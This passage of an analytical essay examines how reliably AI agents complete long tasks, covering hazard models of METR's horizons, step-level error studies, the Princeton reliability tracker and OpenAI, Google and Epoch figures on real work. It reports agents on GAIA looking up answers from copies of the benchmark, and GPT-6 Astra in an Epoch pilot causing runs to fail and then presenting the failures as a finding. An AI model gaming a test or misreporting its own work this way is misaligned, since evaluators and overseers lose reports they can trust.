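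This spread undermines the evidence that persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard. Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, for an average of 45%. On four-hour tasks, it succeeds at half the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of 25%. A single constant hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give only 4% at four hours. A single Weibull curve fitted to the averages will therefore show a declining hazard, even though the hazard is constant within every task, because most runs on hard tasks fail early and the runs that remain are mostly on easy ones.

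Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his original paper, noting that a constant hazard might hold for every task and still not show up in the average. The effect may also explain some of the difference between agents and people, since the human curve combines people of different ability.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the problem is general. If tasks may differ in difficulty by any amount, a Weibull curve with a fitted k of 0.6 can arise from tasks whose true k is 0.6 or anything higher, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. METR's logistic curves have the same ambiguity whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. More data of the same kind would not settle which explanation is true, because they all predict exactly the same curve.

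Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete an equally difficult two-hour task once. The test therefore compares the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time with the length at which it succeeds on both of two attempts half the time. If the second length is half the first, the hazard within tasks is constant. If it is less than half, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if it is more than half, the hazard rises. The first length is 2^(1/k) times the second, where k now describes the hazard within a task rather than the average over many tasks. This works even when tasks vary greatly in difficulty, provided that they vary in the same way at every length.

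When Zhao applied the test to METR's published runs, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising hazard, as would happen if early errors led to later ones. In the newer data, three of the five leading models that could be compared across separate batches of runs also showed signs of a rising hazard, but none of the ten leading models did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

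Zhao's test assumes that repeated runs are independent, but runs launched together might share a fault. It also has to treat a long task as a longer version of a short one, which METR's data cannot confirm because each task appears at only one length. If long tasks are also more complex from the start, k could exceed 1 even if errors don't build up. So Zhao has not shown that the hazard rises, but the result removes most of the reason for thinking that it falls. Ord's original model remains one of several possibilities.

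The average over easy and hard tasks is still the right measure for someone about to give an agent an unfamiliar task, and it too depends on how much difficulty varies. Moss distinguishes the 80% horizon for tasks of average difficulty from the 80% horizon for a task picked at random, which is much shorter because hard tasks lower the success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the first at 21 minutes and the second at less than one minute, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. METR staff replied that their method is closer to the random-task version, and one of them had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's. Competent analysts of the same runs can therefore disagree more than tenfold about how long a task an agent can complete with 80% reliability.

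### What the trend supports, and what would settle the question

Horizons have grown too much for fewer steps alone to explain. Suppose GPT-4 needed ten steps for the four-minute tasks it completed half the time. If its failures came from slips, its per-step reliability was about 93%. At that reliability, an agent would have to finish a twelve-hour task in ten steps to match Opus 4.6's 50% success rate. If Opus 4.6 takes 300 steps, its per-step reliability must be about 99.8%, which makes errors that ruin the task about 29 times rarer. These step counts are invented, but any plausible ones give a large improvement. Differences in difficulty between tasks don't change this conclusion. If Opus 4.6 always completes half the twelve-hour tasks and always fails the rest, its per-step reliability on the ones it completes is even higher.

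It is still unclear how much of the improvement came from making fewer errors in the first place. If GPT-4 failed its short tasks mainly because it lacked knowledge, its error rate per step was lower than the 93% figure implies, and that rate has fallen by less than it seems. Some of the early growth in task horizons was also easier than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 and o1, with horizons of 4 and 40 minutes, are near the two ends of that range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, and their own measure of AI ability, once rescaled, follows METR's trend almost exactly.

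A horizon trend is therefore evidence that, on tasks like METR's, agents now make errors that cause them to fail the task much less often per minute of progress, measured by how long the work would take a human. It doesn't show that they make fewer mistakes per action. It is also very weak evidence about performance at a 99% success rate, because curves that fit the data equally well give very different estimates there.

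Separating the causes requires data from inside the runs. To measure m, e and r separately, researchers would need to count the steps that successive agents take on the same tasks, mark the errors, and record which ones the agent repaired. Using the same surrounding software for every model would keep gains from better tools from being mistaken for gains from better models. To isolate the effect of new knowledge, researchers could track a fixed set of tasks that the older agents sometimes completed, since a rise in success there can't come from agents becoming able to do a kind of task that was previously impossible.

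Zhao proposes observing the same task at several lengths to find out how the hazard changes along it. An experimenter could take a twelve-hour project, define scored stopping points after one, three and six hours of human work, and run the agent many times to each point. They could also plant an error at a chosen point in some runs. If the agent fixes the error, recovery is part of the explanation for long horizons. If the error makes further errors more common, the hazard does rise within a task.

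## What do step-by-step tests and repeated runs show?

Researchers can measure errors per step directly by using a task whose steps they know in advance and can mark individually. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built such a task and removed two other causes of failure, bad planning and missing knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, the test measures only execution, or whether the model carries out the steps correctly.

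### Why accuracy falls along a run

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, an open model and the best of the first group, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that chance would have been 86%. The first step is the easiest because the model adds its number to zero, but accuracy on individual steps kept falling long after that.

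Sinha and colleagues tested two reasons a model might do worse in later turns: the text it has to read gets longer, and that text may contain its own earlier mistakes. To separate these, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the invented history had no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. But the more errors the history contained, the less accurate even these models became. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It fits with pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a list of wrong sums tends to continue with another wrong sum.

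In this experiment, early errors lead to later ones, so the hazard rises within a task. Zhao could only infer this pattern from METR's runs.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. In reasoning mode, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct results over likely continuations, and because the model's input no longer includes its working from earlier turns, so it starts each turn afresh. Deleting older turns from the history also helped models that don't reason, though this works only when the latest total is all that matters. Telling models to check their earlier totals had mixed results. The checks used up the limited amount of text a model can process, and some models made arithmetic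 mistakes while checking.

Reasoning also made much longer runs possible. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of additions that a model could do in a single response with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors are independent, these figures imply one fatal error in about 540, 1,900 and 9,800 additions, respectively. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. Few 25-minute tasks can contain thousands of steps, so errors on steps this easy probably weren't what limited GPT-5 on those tasks.

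Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic work by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require browsing the web and reading files), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a household simulation). They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. For example, an agent that keeps rewording a failed search may be copying its own mistake, or it may just have no other approach to try.

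### Later tests of the same effect

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) shows that error rates can differ between parts of the same step. In the study, the small model Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records without reasoning. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers, and flag the record if its code had appeared before. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in processing the current record stayed at roughly 0.4% per step, while errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

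Part of that rise came from the task getting harder. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier could only come up late in the ledger, and the model missed many of them. It did not get worse at spotting codes from 5 or 40 records earlier. But it flagged new codes as old ones more often, once in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards.

Serval also planted an error, as Zhao had proposed, by adding 10 to the model's count partway through. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the model failed to keep count in every run, so its perfect results on an undisturbed ledger are weak evidence of how well it would keep count in a cluttered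 one.

Models copy mistakes they are shown as well as mistakes they made themselves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions after showing them wrong answers. More than 75% of the wrong answers the models then gave repeated one they had just seen. The experimenters picked the wrong answers they showed at random from the available options, so the models were not just repeating errors they would have made anyway.

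### A million steps without an error

If a model's errors are random, a system can remove them by asking the model the same question several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had failed almost completely beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

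The system, called MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains the current position of the disks, the previous move and the general strategy, but none of the earlier history, so old mistakes cannot mislead the model. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other. It also discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the response has gone wrong. The underlying model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap, non-reasoning model.

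Suppose a single call gives the right move with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong move, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right move wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each call is right with probability p = 0.999 and an answer needs a lead of k = 3 votes to win, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and the chance of a perfect million-step solution is 99.9%. With single calls, that chance would be effectively zero. A lead of four votes would be enough for a billion steps, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

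GPT-4.1-mini made errors as often at the end of this experiment as at the beginning, but the system caught them, which corresponds to raising the repair rate r in the formula for T50. A user of the finished system would see a very large gain in reliability that would not appear in a test of the model alone.

MAKER depends on conditions that ordinary work rarely meets. Someone has to know the strategy and how to divide the task into steps, a short description has to contain everything relevant about the current state, and correct answers have to match exactly so that the system can count votes. A few lines of code would also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this but say they wanted to test long execution, not to find a solution.

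Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. This seems to hold for the Towers of Hanoi, where *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that accuracy falls with length as it would if small random errors added up. It does not hold for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that models were almost perfect on most of its steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. With one call per step and MAKER's voting rule, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces a side (224 moves), never with 15 (255 moves), and 96% of the time with 16 (288 moves). The 16-piece puzzle was easier than the 15-piece one because it didn't contain a step on which the model was consistently wrong.

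Restoring some context solved much of this problem. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, which often exposed the mistake. GPT-5.2 then succeeded every time with 13 to 16 pieces a side and 80% of the time with 17. So isolating each step protects the model from its earlier errors but also removes information it could use to correct them.

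### Longer tasks and newer agents

Leading agents still do worse on longer tasks in 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had agents write code for simulated 3D worlds in which each event must cause the next. Scores for GPT-6 Astra, and for Claude Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code software, fell to about a fifth of their short-task level when the chain of events had 13 steps. A constant loss of about 14% of the score per added step would produce a similar fall, so this doesn't show that errors become more common along the chain. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software, which again shows how much the software around a model matters.

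In the computer-use tests of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. These figures count only fully completed tasks. With credit for partly finished work, GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% overall.

However, agents do not always do worse as runs get longer. *Odysseys* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 hard web tasks, such as planning a weekend trip around hotel prices and baseball fixtures. Its score rose from 44.5% with a limit of 100 steps to 76.5% with 200, and its measured efficiency barely changed. The agent was still doing useful work well past its hundredth step, and many of its failures at the lower limit were runs it had not finished. In some failures at 200 steps, the agent kept gathering information and never wrote the plan.

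### What repeated attempts add

Two measures summarise what happens when an agent attempts the same task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Researchers average pass@k and pass^k over all the tasks in a benchmark. If an agent with a 60% success rate has the same chance on every task, its pass@5 is 99% and its pass^5 is 8%. If it always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four, both are 60%. Pass@k matters when someone can check the results and keep the best one, such as when a program has to pass a test. For an agent that answers customers, every attempt counts, so pass^k is the relevant measure.

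In an early result from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was only 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%, so GPT-4o's failures were concentrated on certain tasks, much as GPT-5's were on METR's.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

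Rabanser and colleagues went beyond repeated attempts and divided reliability into four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They tested 15 models on the 165 GAIA tasks with public answers and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles bookings and refunds. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

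**Consistency** is whether the agent does the same thing each time. Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of the five attempts that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

This is 1 if all five attempts end the same way, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions and their order are between runs, and how much its costs and running times vary.

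**Robustness** is whether the agent copes when conditions change. The researchers made tools fail with 20% probability, changed the names and formats of data, and had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every instruction, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". The score for each kind of change is the success rate with the change divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1.

**Predictability** is whether the agent can tell when it has failed. After finishing a task, the agent states its confidence c between 0 and 1, and the researchers compare this with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², a version of the Brier score. Calibration and discrimination help to explain this score. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent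 states higher confidence for a task it got right than for one it got wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5.

**Safety** covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as charging the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are. Another language model judges both from a record of the run. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

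### Two corrections

The first version of the study, from February 2026, had a mistake in its outcome-consistency formula. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, the original formula divided the variance of the attempts by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from 1. The variance included a correction for estimating a population's variance from a small sample, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1) for K attempts. With five attempts, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, and the program raised the resulting score of −0.25 to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times out of five. Four readers noticed the error, and the final version uses (2p − 1)².

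The other correction was to GAIA, where agents had been able to find the answers. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the current results, the folder that agents could read contained a file with the correct answer to each task. File paths also included the benchmark's name, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website hosting a copy of GAIA and looked up the answer. The researchers removed the answers and the name and blocked the common copies. They also fixed faults that had hindered agents, including one that made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

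This leak happened during the test, not during training, but it has the same effect on the success rate as training contamination. The leak could have exaggerated the gap between accuracy and reliability in the first version if newer agents were better at finding the answers. After both corrections, Princeton reports the same general pattern as before.

### What improved and what did not

The current results add GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which were all clearly more accurate than earlier models. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

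The table below averages the tracker's scores for the five agents with the lowest success rates and the five with the highest. Success rates have risen steadily with release date, so the comparison roughly shows change over time.

| Measure | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
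| Similar order of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Compliance (share of tasks with no violation) | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Calibration and compliance improved most, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Discrimination, meaning how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, is still poor, and on GAIA it got worse in some of the newest models. The order in which agents take actions still varies from run to run about as much as before. Faulty tools cause most agents little trouble, so it is odd that rewording an instruction still causes problems. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to do a task.

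Much of the improvement in calibration could come from agents that were always confident and are now right more often, with little improvement in telling success from failure. An agent that stated 90% confidence after every task would have a calibration score of 0.43 at a 33% success rate and 0.87 at a 77% success rate. The actual scores were 0.54 and 0.86. The weak discrimination scores also suggest this explanation. It matters for the headline result too, because predictability accounts for about 70% of the difference in overall reliability between the two groups.

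### Would the scores register fewer failures?

Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically mean higher reliability. They use accuracy to describe how often an agent fails and reliability to describe the nature of its failures. The distinction is sensible, but it means an agent can fail much less often without a matching rise in its reliability score.

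Robustness is the simplest example of this. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80% to 90% on normal instructions and from 76% to 85.5% on paraphrased ones. Its failure rate on paraphrased instructions falls from 24% to 14.5%, but its robustness score stays at 0.95. Outcome consistency can also be high in an agent that reliably fails, as the bookkeeper example showed. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 17% of the time and scores 0.80 for consistency, while another agent succeeds 79% of the time and scores 0.81.

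The scores also change little when an already reliable agent improves. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success on every task and always states full confidence. If that chance rises to 99.9%, the agent fails a tenth as often. Its outcome consistency rises from 0.96 to almost 1, but this measure makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score. If the agent's actions, costs and robustness stay the same, the overall score rises by less than 0.01.

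A measure closer to what users need is the chance that an agent which has done a task once will do it again. The tracker's figures are enough to estimate this. With five attempts per task, a success rate s and an outcome consistency C, the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed is

pass^2 = s − 5(1 − C)/16

This gives 24% for the five least accurate agents and 71% for the five most accurate. Dividing these figures by each group's success rate gives the chance that an agent will succeed again after succeeding once, which is 72% for the first group and 92% for the second. The risk of failing a task the agent has just completed therefore falls from 28% to 8%. That is a substantial gain in reliability as most people use the word, and it is hard to see in an overall score that rises from 0.73 to 0.85. An 8% risk is far too high for unsupervised work where mistakes have serious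 consequences, so the Princeton study's practical warning still applies.

Rabanser and colleagues list three ways in which they could be wrong. First, their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence it. Second, reliability in their sense might stop mattering if accuracy gets high enough, which they doubt will happen with current kinds of agent. Third, reliability may be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster. The second possibility is the most serious, because their scores rise so little when the failure rate falls. They reply that agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that until they reach it, two agents with equal success rates can differ greatly in how safe they are to use. This is a good reason to measure how agents fail as well as how often, but it doesn't justify treating slow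 growth in the score as slow growth in dependability.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They tested agents on two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each. They also set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero where they could. Agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, in which case they would be less consistent in normal use than these results suggest.

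### Repeated runs on longer tasks

Neither of Princeton's benchmarks systematically varies task length. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested models repeatedly on tasks of different lengths. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, split equally among tasks that take a person under 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of surrounding software, completing 23,392 runs in total.

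With the simpler software, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 50.5% on those of 30 minutes to 2 hours and 52.1% on the longest. Performance on short tasks poorly predicted performance on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the best success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 92.9% to 79.8%. The second kind of software gave the agent a notepad to record what it had learned. The notepad never helped on the longer tasks and made six of the ten models worse, apparently because writing and rereading notes used up steps and space.

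Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster on longer tasks than it would if every step carried the same independent risk of failure. Their evidence is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 22.2% of those lasting 30 minutes to 2 hours. They assume the longer tasks have four times as many steps, so they predict a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%. But under the same assumption, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, was predicted to score 74% but scored 84.8%. The study therefore does not show that errors generally build up over long tasks.

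Khanal and colleagues also found that more capable models' results varied about 2.5 times as much on long tasks as on short ones, while weak models' results varied less on long tasks. They call this a sign of capability. Most of it follows from the success rates alone, since results vary most when the success rate is 50%. Variation therefore increases when a model's success rate falls from 94% to 83%, which is closer to 50%, and decreases when it falls from 18% to 5%.

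The kind of work mattered more than its length. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, which can read and rewrite a whole file at once, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

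## Are agents succeeding more often at real work?

In 2026 OpenAI and Google began publishing figures on how often agents succeed at the jobs their own staff give them. These jobs involve vague requests and faulty tools, which benchmark designers try to keep out.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, gives a fuller record. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them, and 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for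 building research infrastructure.

### How OpenAI estimated success and length

Both the successes and the task lengths are estimates. OpenAI explained its approach in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could bias the success rate either way. The excluded tasks may include failures, such as sessions the researcher abandoned, as well as successes, such as good answers the researcher simply read and used.

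According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the November report used an updated method and counted a success only if nobody had to intervene. The September report also counted successes with human help, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The two reports therefore don't form a single series. The stricter count is the better guide to reliability, because someone has to watch an agent that may need help.

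If the classifier makes the same mistakes every month, the success rates will be wrong but the trend will be roughly right. But the trend will be too steep if newer agents' mistakes are harder to spot. This is a real possibility, since TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

A bigger problem is that researchers choose which tasks to give agents. OpenAI cautions that these choices may have changed, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better delegation could explain part of the rise. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on coding jobs. If monitoring grows from 10% to 39% of its work, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 46%, although it has not improved at either.

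Something like this may have happened. OpenAI's September report found that the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs grew notably between January and August. Monitoring has the highest success rate in the published breakdown, and answering technical questions is not far behind at 72%, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But the September report also says that researchers were handing over higher-level and longer tasks, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was. Even the large shift in the example produces a rise of only 16 points, compared with the 23 that OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. The agents themselves therefore probably improved, but the figures don't show by how much. Comparing success on the same kind and length of work in March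 and October would give a much better answer.

### Failures per hour of work

The constant-hazard model, in which every hour of a task carries the same risk of failure, turns these success rates into failure rates. If S is the success rate on tasks that take a person t hours, then

hazard per hour = −ln S / t

T50 = t × ln 2 / (−ln S)

The table takes three and six hours, the midpoints of OpenAI's two bands, as the typical task lengths.

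| | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, March | 23% | 13% |
| Success rate, October | 46% | 35% |
| Hazard per hour, March | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Hazard per hour, October | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Implied 50% horizon, March | 1.4 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Implied 50% horizon, October | 2.7 hours | 4.0 hours |

The hazard fell by 47% in the shorter band and 49% in the longer one, so the failure rate roughly halved in seven months. This result doesn't depend on the midpoints if the typical length in each band stayed the same. A halving in seven months matches the pace METR first found for its time horizons. At the pace of METR's newer estimate, one doubling every 131 days, the hazard would have fallen by about two thirds over the same period.

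However, a single hazard rate does not fit both bands. With a constant hazard, doubling the task length from three hours to six should square the success rate. In October that would give 0.46², or 21%, but agents succeeded 35% of the time. In March it would give 5%, but they succeeded 13% of the time. The two bands therefore imply different 50% horizons for October, 2.7 hours from the shorter band and 4.0 hours from the longer one.

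A Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change along the task, passes through both October points if its shape parameter k is about 0.44. Its 50% horizon is 2.3 hours, but its 80% horizon is only ten minutes, compared with 52 minutes from the shorter band and 76 minutes from the longer one under the constant-hazard model. A Weibull curve through the March points has a 50% horizon of 37 minutes, so on this reading the horizon grew almost fourfold by October, faster than METR's newer pace. The same four percentages can support both a claim that failures halved and a claim that the 50% horizon nearly quadrupled.

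The curve is fitted to only two points, and k is sensitive to the assumed task lengths. If the typical task in the longer band took five hours instead of six, k for October would be 0.59. A low k also doesn't show that the hazard falls within a task, because OpenAI's figures mix easy and hard work, with success rates from 25% to 79%. Some long tasks may be easy for their length, such as watching a training run for six hours.

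In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the same calculation, October's figures imply that it would complete a task of two eight-hour days without help about 6% of the time, assuming a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of four hours, or 20% of the time with the Weibull curve. This is consistent with the announcement, because an intern gets direction and "can carry out" doesn't specify how often. But the announcement doesn't mean that researchers can hand over two days of work and expect to get it back finished.

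The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's published measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It shows how much work Anthropic gives to Claude, which probably reflects growing trust, but not how often Claude succeeds.

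### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with the company's new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Google's release included a chart of success by task length much like OpenAI's, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

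In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used both companies' charts to find the agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. It was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam compared these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with roughly every five points on this index. Extending that relationship to newer models gives horizons of about six hours for Google, 41 times the figure from its chart, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the figure from its chart. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work, and argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark charts predicted.

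Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's chart, as Naam presents it, goes up to an 80% horizon of four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Four hours is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's.

Another part of the gap may come from differences in who was timed. METR times people who are new to the code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers when METR compared the two. A researcher at OpenAI or Google usually knows the code, so a job that takes the researcher 16 minutes might take METR's contractors between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold and correctly replies that the gap is much bigger, but dividing the gap by 5 to 18 leaves a factor of only about two to eight. At METR's newer pace, horizons grow that much in roughly 4 to 13 months.

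This reply works only if the companies' estimates are for someone who knows the code. OpenAI's September report describes its estimates only as the time "a human" would take. If the classifier estimated the time for someone new to the code, Naam's comparison largely stands.

Staff requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, which shortens the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent's failures on clear requests follow a constant hazard, with a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours and therefore an 80% horizon of 52 minutes. Now suppose 15% of all requests are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls to 14 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only to about two hours. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

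Naam's figure for OpenAI already allows for impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, which is why it is higher than the figure OpenAI reports. Naam says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change the overall conclusions much. The example suggests some caution, since a modest error in the assumed share of impossible requests could move the 80% horizon severalfold, though probably not from 16 minutes to nine hours.

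The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder jobs, including jobs of the same length that they would once have done themselves. This can hold down the measured horizon even as the agents improve. METR, by contrast, gives each new model the same tasks until it revises the suite. With only four months of data from one company, we can't tell slow progress from harder requests.

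Naam's figures are still a good warning for anyone deciding what to delegate. Real office requests include ambiguous ones, and a manager who wants four jobs in five done correctly without help should expect that only for short jobs. The figures are weaker evidence of how fast agents are improving, because the people who supply the tasks are adapting to the agents.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

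The research group Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by choosing the tasks itself and having people grade the results. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The graders used a rubric of requirements that they would also apply to a colleague's work.

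In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' responses so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

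In November, Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index. A model can therefore top an index of many benchmarks and still produce work that Epoch would not accept from a colleague.

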